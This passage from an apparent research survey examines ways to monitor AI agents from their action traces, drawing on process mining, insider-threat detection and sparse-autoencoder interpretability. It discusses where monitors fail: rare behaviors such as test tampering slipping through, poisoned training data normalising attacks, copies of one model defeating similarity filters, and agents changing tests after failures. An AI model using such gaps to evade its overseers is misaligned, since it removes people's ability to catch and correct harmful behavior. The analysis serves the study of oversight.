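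Two of the five scores that Tax and colleagues use would also be useful for dictionaries. Confidence is based on the share of an activity's events that a pattern accounts for. Language fit is the share of a pattern's permitted sequences that occur in the log, so it is a kind of precision for small patterns. It could be calculated for any atom that stores order.

The main weakness of local process models is redundancy. The algorithm scores each pattern separately, so the results include many variations of the same pattern. *Mining Non-Redundant Local Process Models From Sequence Databases* (Tax, 2017) reports 717 patterns from one small example database. Dictionary learning partly counters this because its atoms have to reconstruct the data together. An atom that duplicates another does little to reduce the error, so the sparsity penalty discourages using both. No published study seems to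 compare the two methods on agent traces.

### Maps of agents at work

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a simple calculator application 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 * 4/5. The application had three agents, all using Llama 3.3 70B: one to break the formula into steps, one to calculate, and a manager that was supposed to delegate and never call tools. They treated each combination of agent and tool as an activity and applied two discovery methods to the log. In most runs, the manager did calculations itself. Giving it an empty list of tools did not completely solve the problem, but stricter instructions did. The calculator agent also sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none.

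These are real faults that the developers could fix, but a table counting each agent's calls to each tool would have revealed both. The map was more useful for locating points where runs diverged, which the researchers could then compare with the instructions. They also calculated that about 300 runs have to reach a point to give a 95% chance of seeing a branch that 1% of them take. Only 122 of the 290 runs reached the point they examined, so even a toy calculator would need about 700 runs in total.

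*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner et al., 2026) tested conformance checking on four GPT-4.1 agents that run a simulated coffee shop. Its log format records the tool calls, the cost of each step and, where available, the model's reasoning. In a workshop, eighteen practitioners produced 371 cases, some with deliberately induced failures. The check showed that the order agent had skipped calculating the total, and that the barista agent had skipped estimating the preparation time and then added a step to remake an item. The paper presents these as examples and does not report what share of the induced failures the check caught.

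After exploring the results, 72% of the practitioners rated them helpful or very helpful, and 78% chose the comparison of different paths through the process as one of the most valuable views. But the study did not measure whether they made better decisions, and high ratings don't guarantee that. In the Diplomacy study, the hypotheses that experts rated highest made volunteers less accurate.

There is better evidence that a process map can help with testing. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built directly-follows graphs of four customer-service agents without access to their tool calls. They used a language model to label each turn of a conversation, so that "What is your reservation code?" and "Please provide the confirmation number" count as the same activity. They used the graphs to write tests of points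 where the agent should check something, such as whether the customer has confirmed a cancellation. These tests covered 38.8 to 46.0 distinct checks per agent on average, 0.6 to 9.6 more than tests that a language model wrote from the same conversations without the graph.

The graph for the airline agent has 46 activities but only 54 of the more than 2,000 possible arrows. It is readable because the agent follows fairly strict policies. An open-ended coding agent is more likely to produce a log like the bank employee's.

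### Rules without a map

An overseer can check conformance with separate rules rather than a complete process model. *AgentLTL* does this, using an approach from DECLARE, a process-mining language. A rule might require an agent to cite a source at some point after every search. The compliance score is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total rule weight. A monitor can also enforce some rules by blocking a call before it happens. For example, it can check "test before submitting" when the agent tries to submit. It can't enforce "close every file you open" this way, because the agent could still close the file until the run ends.

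*AgentLTL* tested seven models on artificial tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls. All seven did worst on the overall order of calls, often while still answering correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of the answers right but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. Some of these violations may be harmless. The rules came from a single reference solution per task, so an agent could break them just by making independent calls in a different order.

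Blocking a rule-breaking call the first time, but allowing it if the agent repeated it, raised compliance in five of the seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst option for four models, because it left the agent no chance to recover. Experts would also have to write the rules. This seems manageable for an agent with a fixed job, such as issuing refunds, but it is hard to say in advance what order of calls is right for a general coding agent.

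### From features to corrections

*Semantic Feature Analysis* comes closest to showing that features mined from traces can improve an agent. David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) first use process mining to group the steps of many runs into recurring actions. A language model shortens each output to a plain sentence and proposes features that might separate good runs from bad ones, such as who acts, what they do and under what condition. Each output becomes a row of zeros and ones marking which features are present. A decision tree then finds the features that best predict success, and a language model uses them to write corrections that go into the agent's prompt. These features are similar in form and purpose to a learned dictionary, but a language model proposes them.

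For example, an agent that controls access was instructed to "Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted." When a user was authorized but untrusted, the agent sometimes granted access and sometimes refused. The most informative features were how the agent refused and how it stated the condition. The resulting correction was to refuse if either condition held, and accuracy rose from 50% to 87% with gpt-oss-120b.

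The main tests included GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that required web searches. With the smallest budget, the corrections raised the accuracy of an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.0% to 75.2%. Five competing methods that improve prompts by trying out candidates returned the original prompt, because the budget allowed too few trials. The 5.2-point gain amounts to 11 more successes in 210 runs, spread over only 42 tasks. Repeated tests of the same corrections varied by about 2 points, so chance could explain part of the gain. A larger budget produced a statistically significant gain of about 9 points.

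It is less clear that the features caused the improvement. David and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using gpt-oss-120b. On GAIA, keeping the features but removing the decision tree's ranking lowered the score by 8.6 points, while removing everything derived from the features, including the ranking, lowered it by only 0.5. So a language model given only the current prompt and examples of good and bad outputs wrote corrections that were almost as good, and adding unranked features apparently made its corrections worse. On HotpotQA, which tests questions that require combining several documents, the features added 7.8 points.

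The researchers had planned to use corrections only from decision trees that could predict success reasonably well, but using corrections from all trees worked better on average. Good corrections therefore don't prove that the features identified the causes of failure. Some of the failure patterns that the method found were more common in successful runs than in failed ones. On one benchmark, for example, agents repeated an earlier step's work in 80% of failed runs and 92% of successful ones.

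### Permitted order and present patterns

A process model specifies which orders of steps are permitted, so an overseer can use it to check whether a run followed the rules. A sparse code lists the patterns present in a run but doesn't indicate whether they are right or wrong. This difference matters a lot when the agent omits a required step. If the agent skips a test, aligning the run with the process model can reveal the omission because the model includes that step. With a sparse code, an overseer would have to notice that the atom for testing is missing and know that it should be there.

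However, conformance checking depends on the quality of the procedure that runs are checked against. If developers mine the process model from past runs instead of writing it themselves, it describes what agents usually did, which may not be what they should do. For example, if agents in those runs regularly changed a test after it failed, the mined model would permit this, and a new run that did the same would have perfect fitness. A dictionary would not mark the behavior as wrong either, but it might represent it with a separate atom, and a person could then notice the behavior and forbid it.

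The two methods could therefore work together, with a dictionary to discover patterns and rules to define when they are acceptable. Process mining already has a precedent for using discovered patterns as activities in *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (Tax, 2019), which includes a method that uses local process models for event abstraction. With atoms as activities, a rule could require human approval whenever an agent submits after "change an existing test". The atoms would need positions in the trace, as convolutional atoms have, because a plain list of weights doesn't show their order. They would also need to be reliable, since the rule would report false violations if the test-change atom also activated when an agent merely renamed a test file.

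## What does the monitoring of human users teach?

Companies and researchers have analyzed logs of human behavior for decades, in a field often called user-behavior analytics. Its product branch groups users by what they click, to learn how people use a website or app. Its security branch models normal behavior and flags departures from it. Both use event logs much like agent traces. Product researchers have sometimes tested whether people can interpret the groups they find, which is directly relevant to behavior features. Security researchers have mostly found that unusual behavior is fairly easy to detect and that very little of it is harmful.

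### Grouping people by their clicks

A clickstream is the ordered record of one person's actions on a site or app. In *Unsupervised Clickstream Clustering for User Behavior Analysis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied clickstreams from about 100,000 users of Whisper, an app for anonymous messages, and about 16,000 accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. Renren had already suspended 9,994 of its accounts in the study as fake, so the researchers could check their clusters against known cases.

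The method counts short sequences, as one might with windows of a trace, but it also includes the pauses between clicks. Two users are similar if they produce the same sequences in similar proportions. The algorithm splits the users into clusters and finds the sequences that best distinguish each cluster from everyone else. It then sets those sequences aside and splits the cluster again using the rest, which can reveal less obvious habits. The sequences it sets aside also describe the cluster.

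On Renren, one cluster contained 95% of the fake accounts and only 0.74% of the normal ones. Accounts in one of its subclusters sent about 25 friend requests a day, while those in another sent about 9, possibly to avoid detection. The suspensions confirm that the accounts were fake, but not that their owners had different strategies.

A check on Whisper was less convincing. The researchers used the clusters to find people whom another user had blocked at least once. Of those they picked, 73% had been blocked, but so had 68% of all users in the data, so picking everyone would have done nearly as well.

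Wang and colleagues also tested whether people could interpret the clusters. Fifteen computer science students tried the Whisper app and then described each of 37 clusters in one sentence. Three other students judged how many of the 15 descriptions of each cluster agreed. Most often, about 9 to 12 did, a score of 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions agreed less for more specific clusters and for those that involved more types of event. Dictionary atoms are supposed to be specific, so people may also disagree about what they mean.

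Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a description is right. One Whisper cluster contains 7,026 people who often block others in private chats. The researchers call them hostile, but also suggest that many attract harassment because they post sexual messages. The log records who blocked someone but not whom they blocked, so fifteen students could all correctly write "blocks people in chat" and still be unable to tell whether a given person was the harasser or the target.

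### Short sequences as a definition of normal

An early and influential security method uses even simpler patterns. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded system calls, which are a running program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. For each call, they listed which calls followed it one step later, two steps later and so on during normal operation. They then counted how many pairs of calls in a new record were missing from the list.

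The method is easy to apply to agents. Suppose the only normal run on record is S R E T U (search, read, edit, test, submit), and the list covers the next three steps. The table compares two new runs with it.

| New run | What the agent does | Pairs not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| S R E R U | Rereads the file, then submits without testing | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| S R E R T U | Rereads the file, tests, then submits | 8 of 12 (67%) |

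The more careful agent gets the higher abnormality score because its extra step shifts every later step. A longer list of normal runs would fix this case only if it included runs in which agents reread files.

Forrest and colleagues built their list for sendmail, a program that delivers email, from 112 artificial messages designed to cover its normal uses. With sequences of six calls, successful attacks produced mismatches in 0.3% to 4.2% of pairs. A harmless configuration error, in which two accounts forward mail to each other forever, produced mismatches in 1.8%. Any threshold low enough to catch every attack would therefore also flag the error. The study gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary use because the researchers added every mismatch from normal messages to the list. For a follow-up paper, *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji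 also collected normal behavior from a live system.

### Impostors at the command line

People vary more than mail programs do. *Computer Intrusion* (Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2001) describes a test that used 15,000 commands from each of about 70 people. The researchers chose 50 people as targets and inserted stretches of the other 20 people's commands into the targets' records. Six methods each built a profile from a target's first 5,000 commands, then checked the rest for impostors in blocks of 100. None of the investigators knew where the inserted commands were.

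| Method | What triggers an alarm | False alarms | Impostor blocks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Rare commands that are new for this user | 1.4% | 39.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual steps from one command to the next | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Unusual longer sequences, or unusual commands if many are new | 3.2% | 49.3% |
| Compression | Commands that compress poorly when added to the user's history | 5.0% | 34.2% |
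| Sequence-Match | Little overlap with the user's past ten-command sequences | 3.7% | 36.8% |
| IPAM | Commands that are hard to predict from the one before | 2.7% | 41.1% |

The researchers set a target false-alarm rate of 1% for the first four methods, but none met it. When they varied the thresholds, Uniqueness did best at false-alarm rates between 1% and 5%, even though it ignores the order of commands. Order did matter in some cases. One impostor repeated three commands in an order the target had never used, although the target had used each command before. The methods that track transitions reacted strongly, while the scores of the others fell.

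The impostors were ordinary people doing their own work, so the experiment tested how well methods detect a different typist rather than harmful behavior. Impostors were also fairly common, at 4.74% of the blocks, yet only about a third of the Bayes method's alarms would have been real.

### Ten harmful sessions in a million

The share of alarms that are real drops much further when harm is rare. Suppose ten sessions in a million are harmful, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of both the harmful and the harmless sessions. On average, it catches 9.9 harmful sessions and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, reviewers would spend about 1,700 hours to find about ten harmful sessions.

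In general, if p is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Here p is 1 in 100,000. A perfect detection rate would add only a tenth of a real alarm, so the false-alarm rate matters far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
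| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Axelsson (2000) made this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and reached a similar target. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector for a small office with two attacks a day needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors he found suitable test results for were at least ten times worse.

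The same arithmetic applies to the Renren result, where fake accounts made up 62% of the sample. If only 1 in 1,000 accounts were fake and the error rates stayed the same, just 11% of the accounts in the "fake" cluster would be fake.

When threats are rare, a detector can miss all of them and still have high accuracy. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested language models on 381 normal logs and four threats, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 99% accurate.

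The base rate also depends on the unit of analysis. Many studies of insider threats (harm by people with legitimate access) use CERT, a synthetic dataset of activity at an imaginary company. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), 7,316 of the 32.8 million activities in one version are abnormal, about 1 in 4,500. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) grouped part of the same data by person and day, and 1 in 79 of those units was malicious. Its detection rules reduced false alarms from about 80 a day to 6. But the paper treats CERT as real company data, and the imaginary employees are probably too predictable to give a realistic false-alarm rate.

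### Ten audits a day

Better evidence comes from Google, which has used a detector called Facade on its own employees since 2018. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe a test in which they asked 15 employees to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. The detector had to find them in a company of more than 100,000 people. If analysts investigated the ten most suspicious people each day, they would catch three or four of the 15, assuming they recognized every attacker they investigated.

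Kantchelian and colleagues chose to miss most attackers so that analysts could handle the alarms. Ranking people instead of single events helped a lot. The most suspicious attack event had a false-alarm rate below 0.0003%, but with ten billion events a year, that could still mean up to about 80 false alarms a day.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) also measures detectors by what they find within a fixed number of false alarms. In a simulated company, a set of known attack signatures found 73% of attacks, but with 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, it found only 1%. A method that combined weak signals and gave more weight to rare ones found 49% with at most ten false alarms a day. But on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods found the simulated attackers within that limit only once. The simulated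 company had complete logs and reliable links between them, which real companies often lack.

Anyone who wants to use behavior features as alarms should report results in this form. A dictionary atom that is active in 80% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones may look excellent in a table but still be useless as an alarm.

### Unusual, but for whom?

Facade does not simply flag rare actions. It compares each action *a* with its context *c*, meaning the person's role and colleagues. In theory, its training makes it rank events by a quantity called lift:

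P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c)) = P(a | c) / P(a).

An action with low lift is suspicious. Suppose that coding agents edit existing tests in 10% of all runs, in 40% of runs whose task is to update tests, and in 1% of runs whose instructions say to leave the tests alone. Dividing by the overall rate gives the edit a lift of 4 when the task is to update tests and 0.1 when the instructions rule it out. A dictionary learned from actions alone would give the edit the same atom in both cases, so an overseer would need to consider the task as well as the atom to tell whether the edit was suspicious.

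Context makes unusual behavior a more informative signal, but unusual still isn't the same as harmful. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect an employee who misuses files relevant to their own work. Many of the worrying things that coding agents do are similar. For example, an agent that weakens a test is usually working on the project the test belongs to.

A detector can also learn to treat harmful behavior as normal if that behavior is common enough in its training data. Kantchelian and colleagues added copies of the simulated attacks, labeled as normal activity, to Facade's training data. With up to four copies, the detector could still find attack events by flagging 1 event in 100,000. With 256 copies, it did worse than chance. A process model mined from past runs has the same weakness. Monitored people or machines may also deliberately imitate normal behavior,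 so a normal profile does not prove good intentions.

### When the old profile is wrong

People change jobs, start new projects and install new software, so their old profiles gradually stop describing them. Updating the profile can correct for this drift, but an update can include an impostor's behavior. Schonlau and colleagues therefore left out data that had triggered alarms. This meant the compression method kept only low-scoring data, which lowered its estimate of a typical score and, with it, the alarm threshold. Eventually, ordinary variation began to trigger alarms. The compression method and Sequence-Match did better without updates, while Uniqueness and the hybrid Markov method did better with them.

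To handle drift, Facade instead identifies people by their current colleagues, and files by who has recently opened them, rather than by name. When someone changes teams, the inputs reflect the move, so the model can stay the same. At the low false-alarm rates that matter, a model whose training data ended a year before the simulated attacks detected them about as well as one trained on recent data. This suggests that information that changes often, such as an agent's current task and permissions, should be supplied separately rather than built into the learned dictionary.

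### Checking alarms instead of features

Of the systems described here, only the clickstream clusters were tested to see whether people could say what they meant. The security studies mainly checked whether alarms coincided with attacks. Schonlau and colleagues examined individual users' scores and traced one set of alarms to the repeated three-command sequence, but they did not test whether anyone else could interpret the scores. In *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, Ben Salem and Stolfo modeled how people search because they wanted features that reveal a user's intent. That is a sensible way to choose features, but it doesn't show how to interpret features that an algorithm has found.

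Security teams can often manage without interpretable features, because an analyst who receives an alarm can look at the files, ask a manager or call the employee. An overseer who wants a dictionary to explain agents' behavior needs the features to be right, and decades of work on alarms provide little evidence about whether they would be.

### From employees to agents

The base-rate arithmetic and the need for context apply unchanged to agents. Facade itself does not transfer to them, because it describes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers. Kantchelian and colleagues say that finding suitable features for AI agents is an open question.

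Agents have a large advantage over people as objects of study because researchers can often rerun them from the same starting state. If an agent submits an untested edit, a researcher can restore the files and instructions and run the agent another 100 times. If it skips the test in 60 of those runs, the atom describes a habit in that situation, but if it never skips the test again, the original run was probably a fluke. Reruns require a saved copy of everything the agent could affect, which is difficult to make if the agent used live websites or sent emails.

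Agents are in some ways harder to monitor than employees, because a million sessions may all come from copies of one model rather than from many different people. A fault in that model can appear in all its copies at once, and the base rate of harmful sessions can jump. If an update raised the number of harmful sessions in the earlier example from ten to 10,000, half of the alarms would be real.

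Copies of an agent also undermine one of Facade's most effective filters. The filter ignores an unusual action if several people with similar colleagues do something similar, on the assumption that they share a legitimate reason and that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. For requests to internal websites and services, this reduced false alarms more than twentyfold at the strictest thresholds. But several copies of an agent may take the same harmful action simply because they are the same model, so their similar behavior is not good evidence of a legitimate reason.

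A model update can also make every profile outdated at once, whereas employees rarely all change jobs on the same day. Even a change of settings can do this. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, checked its work far more often at a higher reasoning effort. A developer can prepare by running the new version on old tasks and building a new profile before release. A customer who rents the model may not know about the change until the monitoring system starts raising alarms.

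## What have features learned from model activations taught about meaning?

Researchers have tested what learned features mean far more thoroughly on activations than on behavior, with mixed results. Many activation features are easy to name, and artificially increasing some of them changes a model's output as their names suggest. But a feature with a good name can still fail to activate when it should, vanish when researchers repeat the training, or come from an untrained network. Most of these defects seem to come from the learning method rather than from the activations, so behavior features may well share them, though no published study seems to have checked a dictionary of agent actions for any of them.

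### Naming a feature and testing the name

Templeton and colleagues named the features of Claude 3 Sonnet by looking at the text that activated them most strongly. For four features, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 activating passages per feature fit the name. Passages with strong activations fit well. Weak activations were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded slightly to other San Francisco landmarks. These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The researchers found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, and left most of that question to future work.

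The researchers also tested names by clamping, or holding a feature at an artificial value while the model runs. When they clamped the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not to typos in English prose. When they turned it up on correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they turned it down on faulty code, Claude predicted what the code would have produced without the bug. The researchers had named the features only by reading text, and the names still predicted these effects, which is good evidence that the features play a part in the model's computation.

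Clamping needs a control, because adding almost any large vector to a model's activations could change its output. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after training on math problems. They found that the features that grew most concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Adding these features to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Adding random directions, as a control, had no comparable effect. The share of correct answers regardless of format changed much less, so most of the early gain was in formatting.

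A feature learned from a behavior log can't be tested by increasing its weight, as an activation feature can, because that would change the reconstructed record but not what the agent did. Its name therefore has to be supported by other evidence, and the known defects of activation features indicate which evidence to distrust.

### Features with holes in them

A broad feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Researchers call this splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their SAE with about 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. An overseer might want one atom for all repairs or separate atoms for different kinds of repair, so splitting is not necessarily a problem.

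Absorption is worse, because a feature that looks complete fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seems to respond to words beginning with S, and does so quite well, with an F1 of 0.81. But it is not active on the word "short", where a separate feature for "short" is active instead. Deleting the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. Deleting only the part of it that did not point in the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect. So the model still represented the first letter, but the SAE had stored this information in the more specific feature.

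The sparsity penalty encourages this whenever one pattern occurs only with another. Suppose pattern *a* is a repair loop of edits and tests, and pattern *b* is a change to an existing test, which these agents make only during repair loops. The patterns do not overlap, and each has length 1. The table compares two dictionaries that can both reconstruct every run exactly.

| Run | Weights with atoms *a* and *b* | Penalty | Weights with atoms *a* and (*a* + *b*)/√2 | Penalty |
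|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repair loop | 1 and 0 | λ | 1 and 0 | λ |
| Repair loop with a changed test | 1 and 1 | 2λ | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has the lower penalty, so the algorithm selects it. People would probably name its first atom "repair loop", because the atom is active in every ordinary repair loop. But an overseer who used that atom to collect repair loops for review would miss exactly the runs in which the agent changed a test.

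Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Behavior features should be prone to it too, because actions form hierarchies. For example, every edit to a test file is also a file edit. Limiting the number of active atoms encourages absorption just as a sparsity penalty does, because combining two patterns in one atom allows another atom to be active.

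Absorption should be easier to detect in traces than in activations. If an atom's name describes a pattern of events, a researcher can search the log for that pattern and count how often the atom is inactive when it occurs. If these misses are concentrated in one kind of run, that would suggest absorption. This only works for names that can be turned into a search, such as "repair loop" but not "careful work".

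Splitting may result partly from forcing the code to be too sparse. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. Detection of text with the prefix "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest ones. Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing size or sparsity was not enough to solve absorption. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts and measured how well the best feature detected a concept, not how often a specific feature absorbed a general one. For traces, it would be sensible to train dictionaries at several sizes and sparsity levels and check whether an atom starts to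 fire on cases it had missed.

### A new seed, a new dictionary

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of another and counted the pair as shared if its vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs for the much smaller Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

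A feature with a good description in one run did not always reappear in another. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other run responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the researchers matched features by their decoder vectors alone and used a smaller dictionary. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features were active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and tended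 to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Deleting them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one to offset their lower frequency.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each run divided that region differently. This is reassuring for someone who wants a good reconstruction, but less so for an overseer, who needs the individual atoms and may care most about the rare ones.

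Small dictionaries are more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a 2025 paper that sorts the sentences in models' reasoning into categories, trained an SAE with only 15 features five times, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between runs. A behavior dictionary of 200 atoms might also be fairly stable, since it would be much closer to this size than to 131,000. But each atom in a 15-atom dictionary has to be broad, and a category such as "testing" adds little to an event alphabet that already contains it.

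Better training methods also make features more consistent between seeds. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a search for the best sparse code for each sample, as older dictionary-learning methods do. Averaged over four small vision and language models, matched atoms from different seeds had a similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six SAE methods but only 1.9% above the best of them. The weights were also 13.3% more consistent than with the best alternative. *Aligned Training* (2026) also reports better agreement between seeds, by modifying how ordinary SAEs are trained. Searching for each code separately is slow for billions of activations, but would be practical for most collections of traces. This is another reason to start with a method like K-SVD, which already works this way.

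A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommends reporting stability across seeds together with reconstruction error. A researcher could train ten versions of a behavior dictionary and list, next to each atom's name, how many versions contain it. They would first have to remove near-duplicates, which can inflate agreement. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, a version without a penalty for similar atoms had higher agreement than the full method (0.85 compared with 0.78), but 5,564 of its 12,288 atoms were duplicates. High agreement would also not rule out absorption, because the training objective favors absorption in every run.

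### No single correct list

When different runs give different dictionaries, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating any one of them as the right one. Leask and colleagues combined features from SAEs of different sizes and showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first, and found that features in a large dictionary often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one. Chanin and colleagues mention an earlier example of the same method, in which a feature for Einstein separated into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Larger dictionaries are more detailed, but their features are not necessarily more basic. Leask and colleagues suggest that, unless someone finds a better method, researchers should choose the size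 that suits their task.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of concept vectors, and the data contain a rich enough variety of combinations, there is only one efficient dictionary. Any smaller dictionary that describes the data exactly must use at least twice as many atoms for some input. In their example, someone often sees a tree next to a sidewalk and invents a word for the combination. A tree without a sidewalk is then awkward to describe, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better in the long run.

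Their experiments give the theory some support. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal component analysis, an older method without a sparsity requirement, usually found almost no shared features. But both models produce embeddings of text rather than choose actions.

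The case for a single correct dictionary is weaker for behavior than for activations, since we have no reason to assume that an agent's log is a sum of a fixed set of habits. "Search, read, edit" could reasonably be one atom or two. Researchers could still train dictionaries of several sizes and keep the atoms that appear in most of them, which would at least exclude atoms that depend on an arbitrary choice of size.

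### What an algorithm can recover

Guarantees that an algorithm will find the true dictionary assume that few atoms are active at once, that the atoms overlap little, and that there are enough samples. Choi and colleagues point out that one standard guarantee also requires the algorithm to start close to the true dictionary, which nobody can check on real data.

Peng and colleagues prove a result for the more realistic case in which the dictionary has too few atoms for everything in the data. Let pᵢ be the share of samples that contain pattern i, and number the patterns from most to least common. A dictionary with m atoms is guaranteed to recover pattern i if

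pᵢ ≥ C · (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …),

where C is a constant. The sum covers all the patterns that are too rare to be among the top m. Even if C were 1, a behavior that occurs in one window in 1,000 would be guaranteed an atom only if all the patterns outside the top m had a combined frequency of no more than one in 1,000. The guarantee is pessimistic, and simulations recovered many more patterns than it promises. But it does suggest that rare behaviors will be the first to go missing.

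The theorem also assumes that any two patterns sometimes occur apart. Some scaffolds violate this assumption. Agentless, for example, follows a fixed script of 13 steps, so no algorithm could determine from its traces alone which of those steps belong together.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how many features SAEs could recover from artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of them, and the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they recovered were common ones. Choi and colleagues' method recovered almost everything in their own artificial tests, including those with very uneven frequencies. But those tests used at most 16 features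 per dimension of the data, while Korznikov and colleagues used 32, which makes the features harder to separate.

Real models show a similar pattern. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary needs around a billion active features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If something similar holds for traces, a dictionary of 200 atoms would mostly cover behaviors that occur in at least one window in a few hundred. Test tampering could easily be rarer than that. A researcher could test this by inserting a known sequence into real traces at different rates and measuring how common it has to be before an atom appears for it.

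Training can also settle on a wrong solution even when a better one exists. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a simple example that translates easily to traces. Suppose half the windows contain only a survey and the other half only a test loop. The dictionary has two atoms, but the first is half survey and half test loop, and the second is never active. The algorithm improves the atoms and the weights in turn:

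1. It keeps the weights fixed and looks for a better first atom. The atom has to serve both kinds of window equally, so an even mixture is already the best choice.
2. It keeps the atoms fixed and looks for better weights. A weight of 1 is already the best for both kinds of window.

Neither step changes anything, even though a dictionary with one atom for each behavior would have no error. The mixed atom would get a confusing name, or a misleading one if people looked at only a few survey windows.

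Tang and colleagues show that the opposite problem occurs when there are more atoms than true features. Many different dictionaries can then reach zero error, including some that contain none of the true features. So neither a stable error nor a very low one means that the atoms are right, and the same applies to NMF and K-SVD. Replacing unused atoms and starting from several seeds should help with the first problem. For the second, Tang and colleagues propose fixing some atoms to known directions, which improved recovery in their experiments. In a behavior dictionary, the fixed atoms could be patterns developers have already named, such as reproducing a bug.

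### Convincing names from random networks

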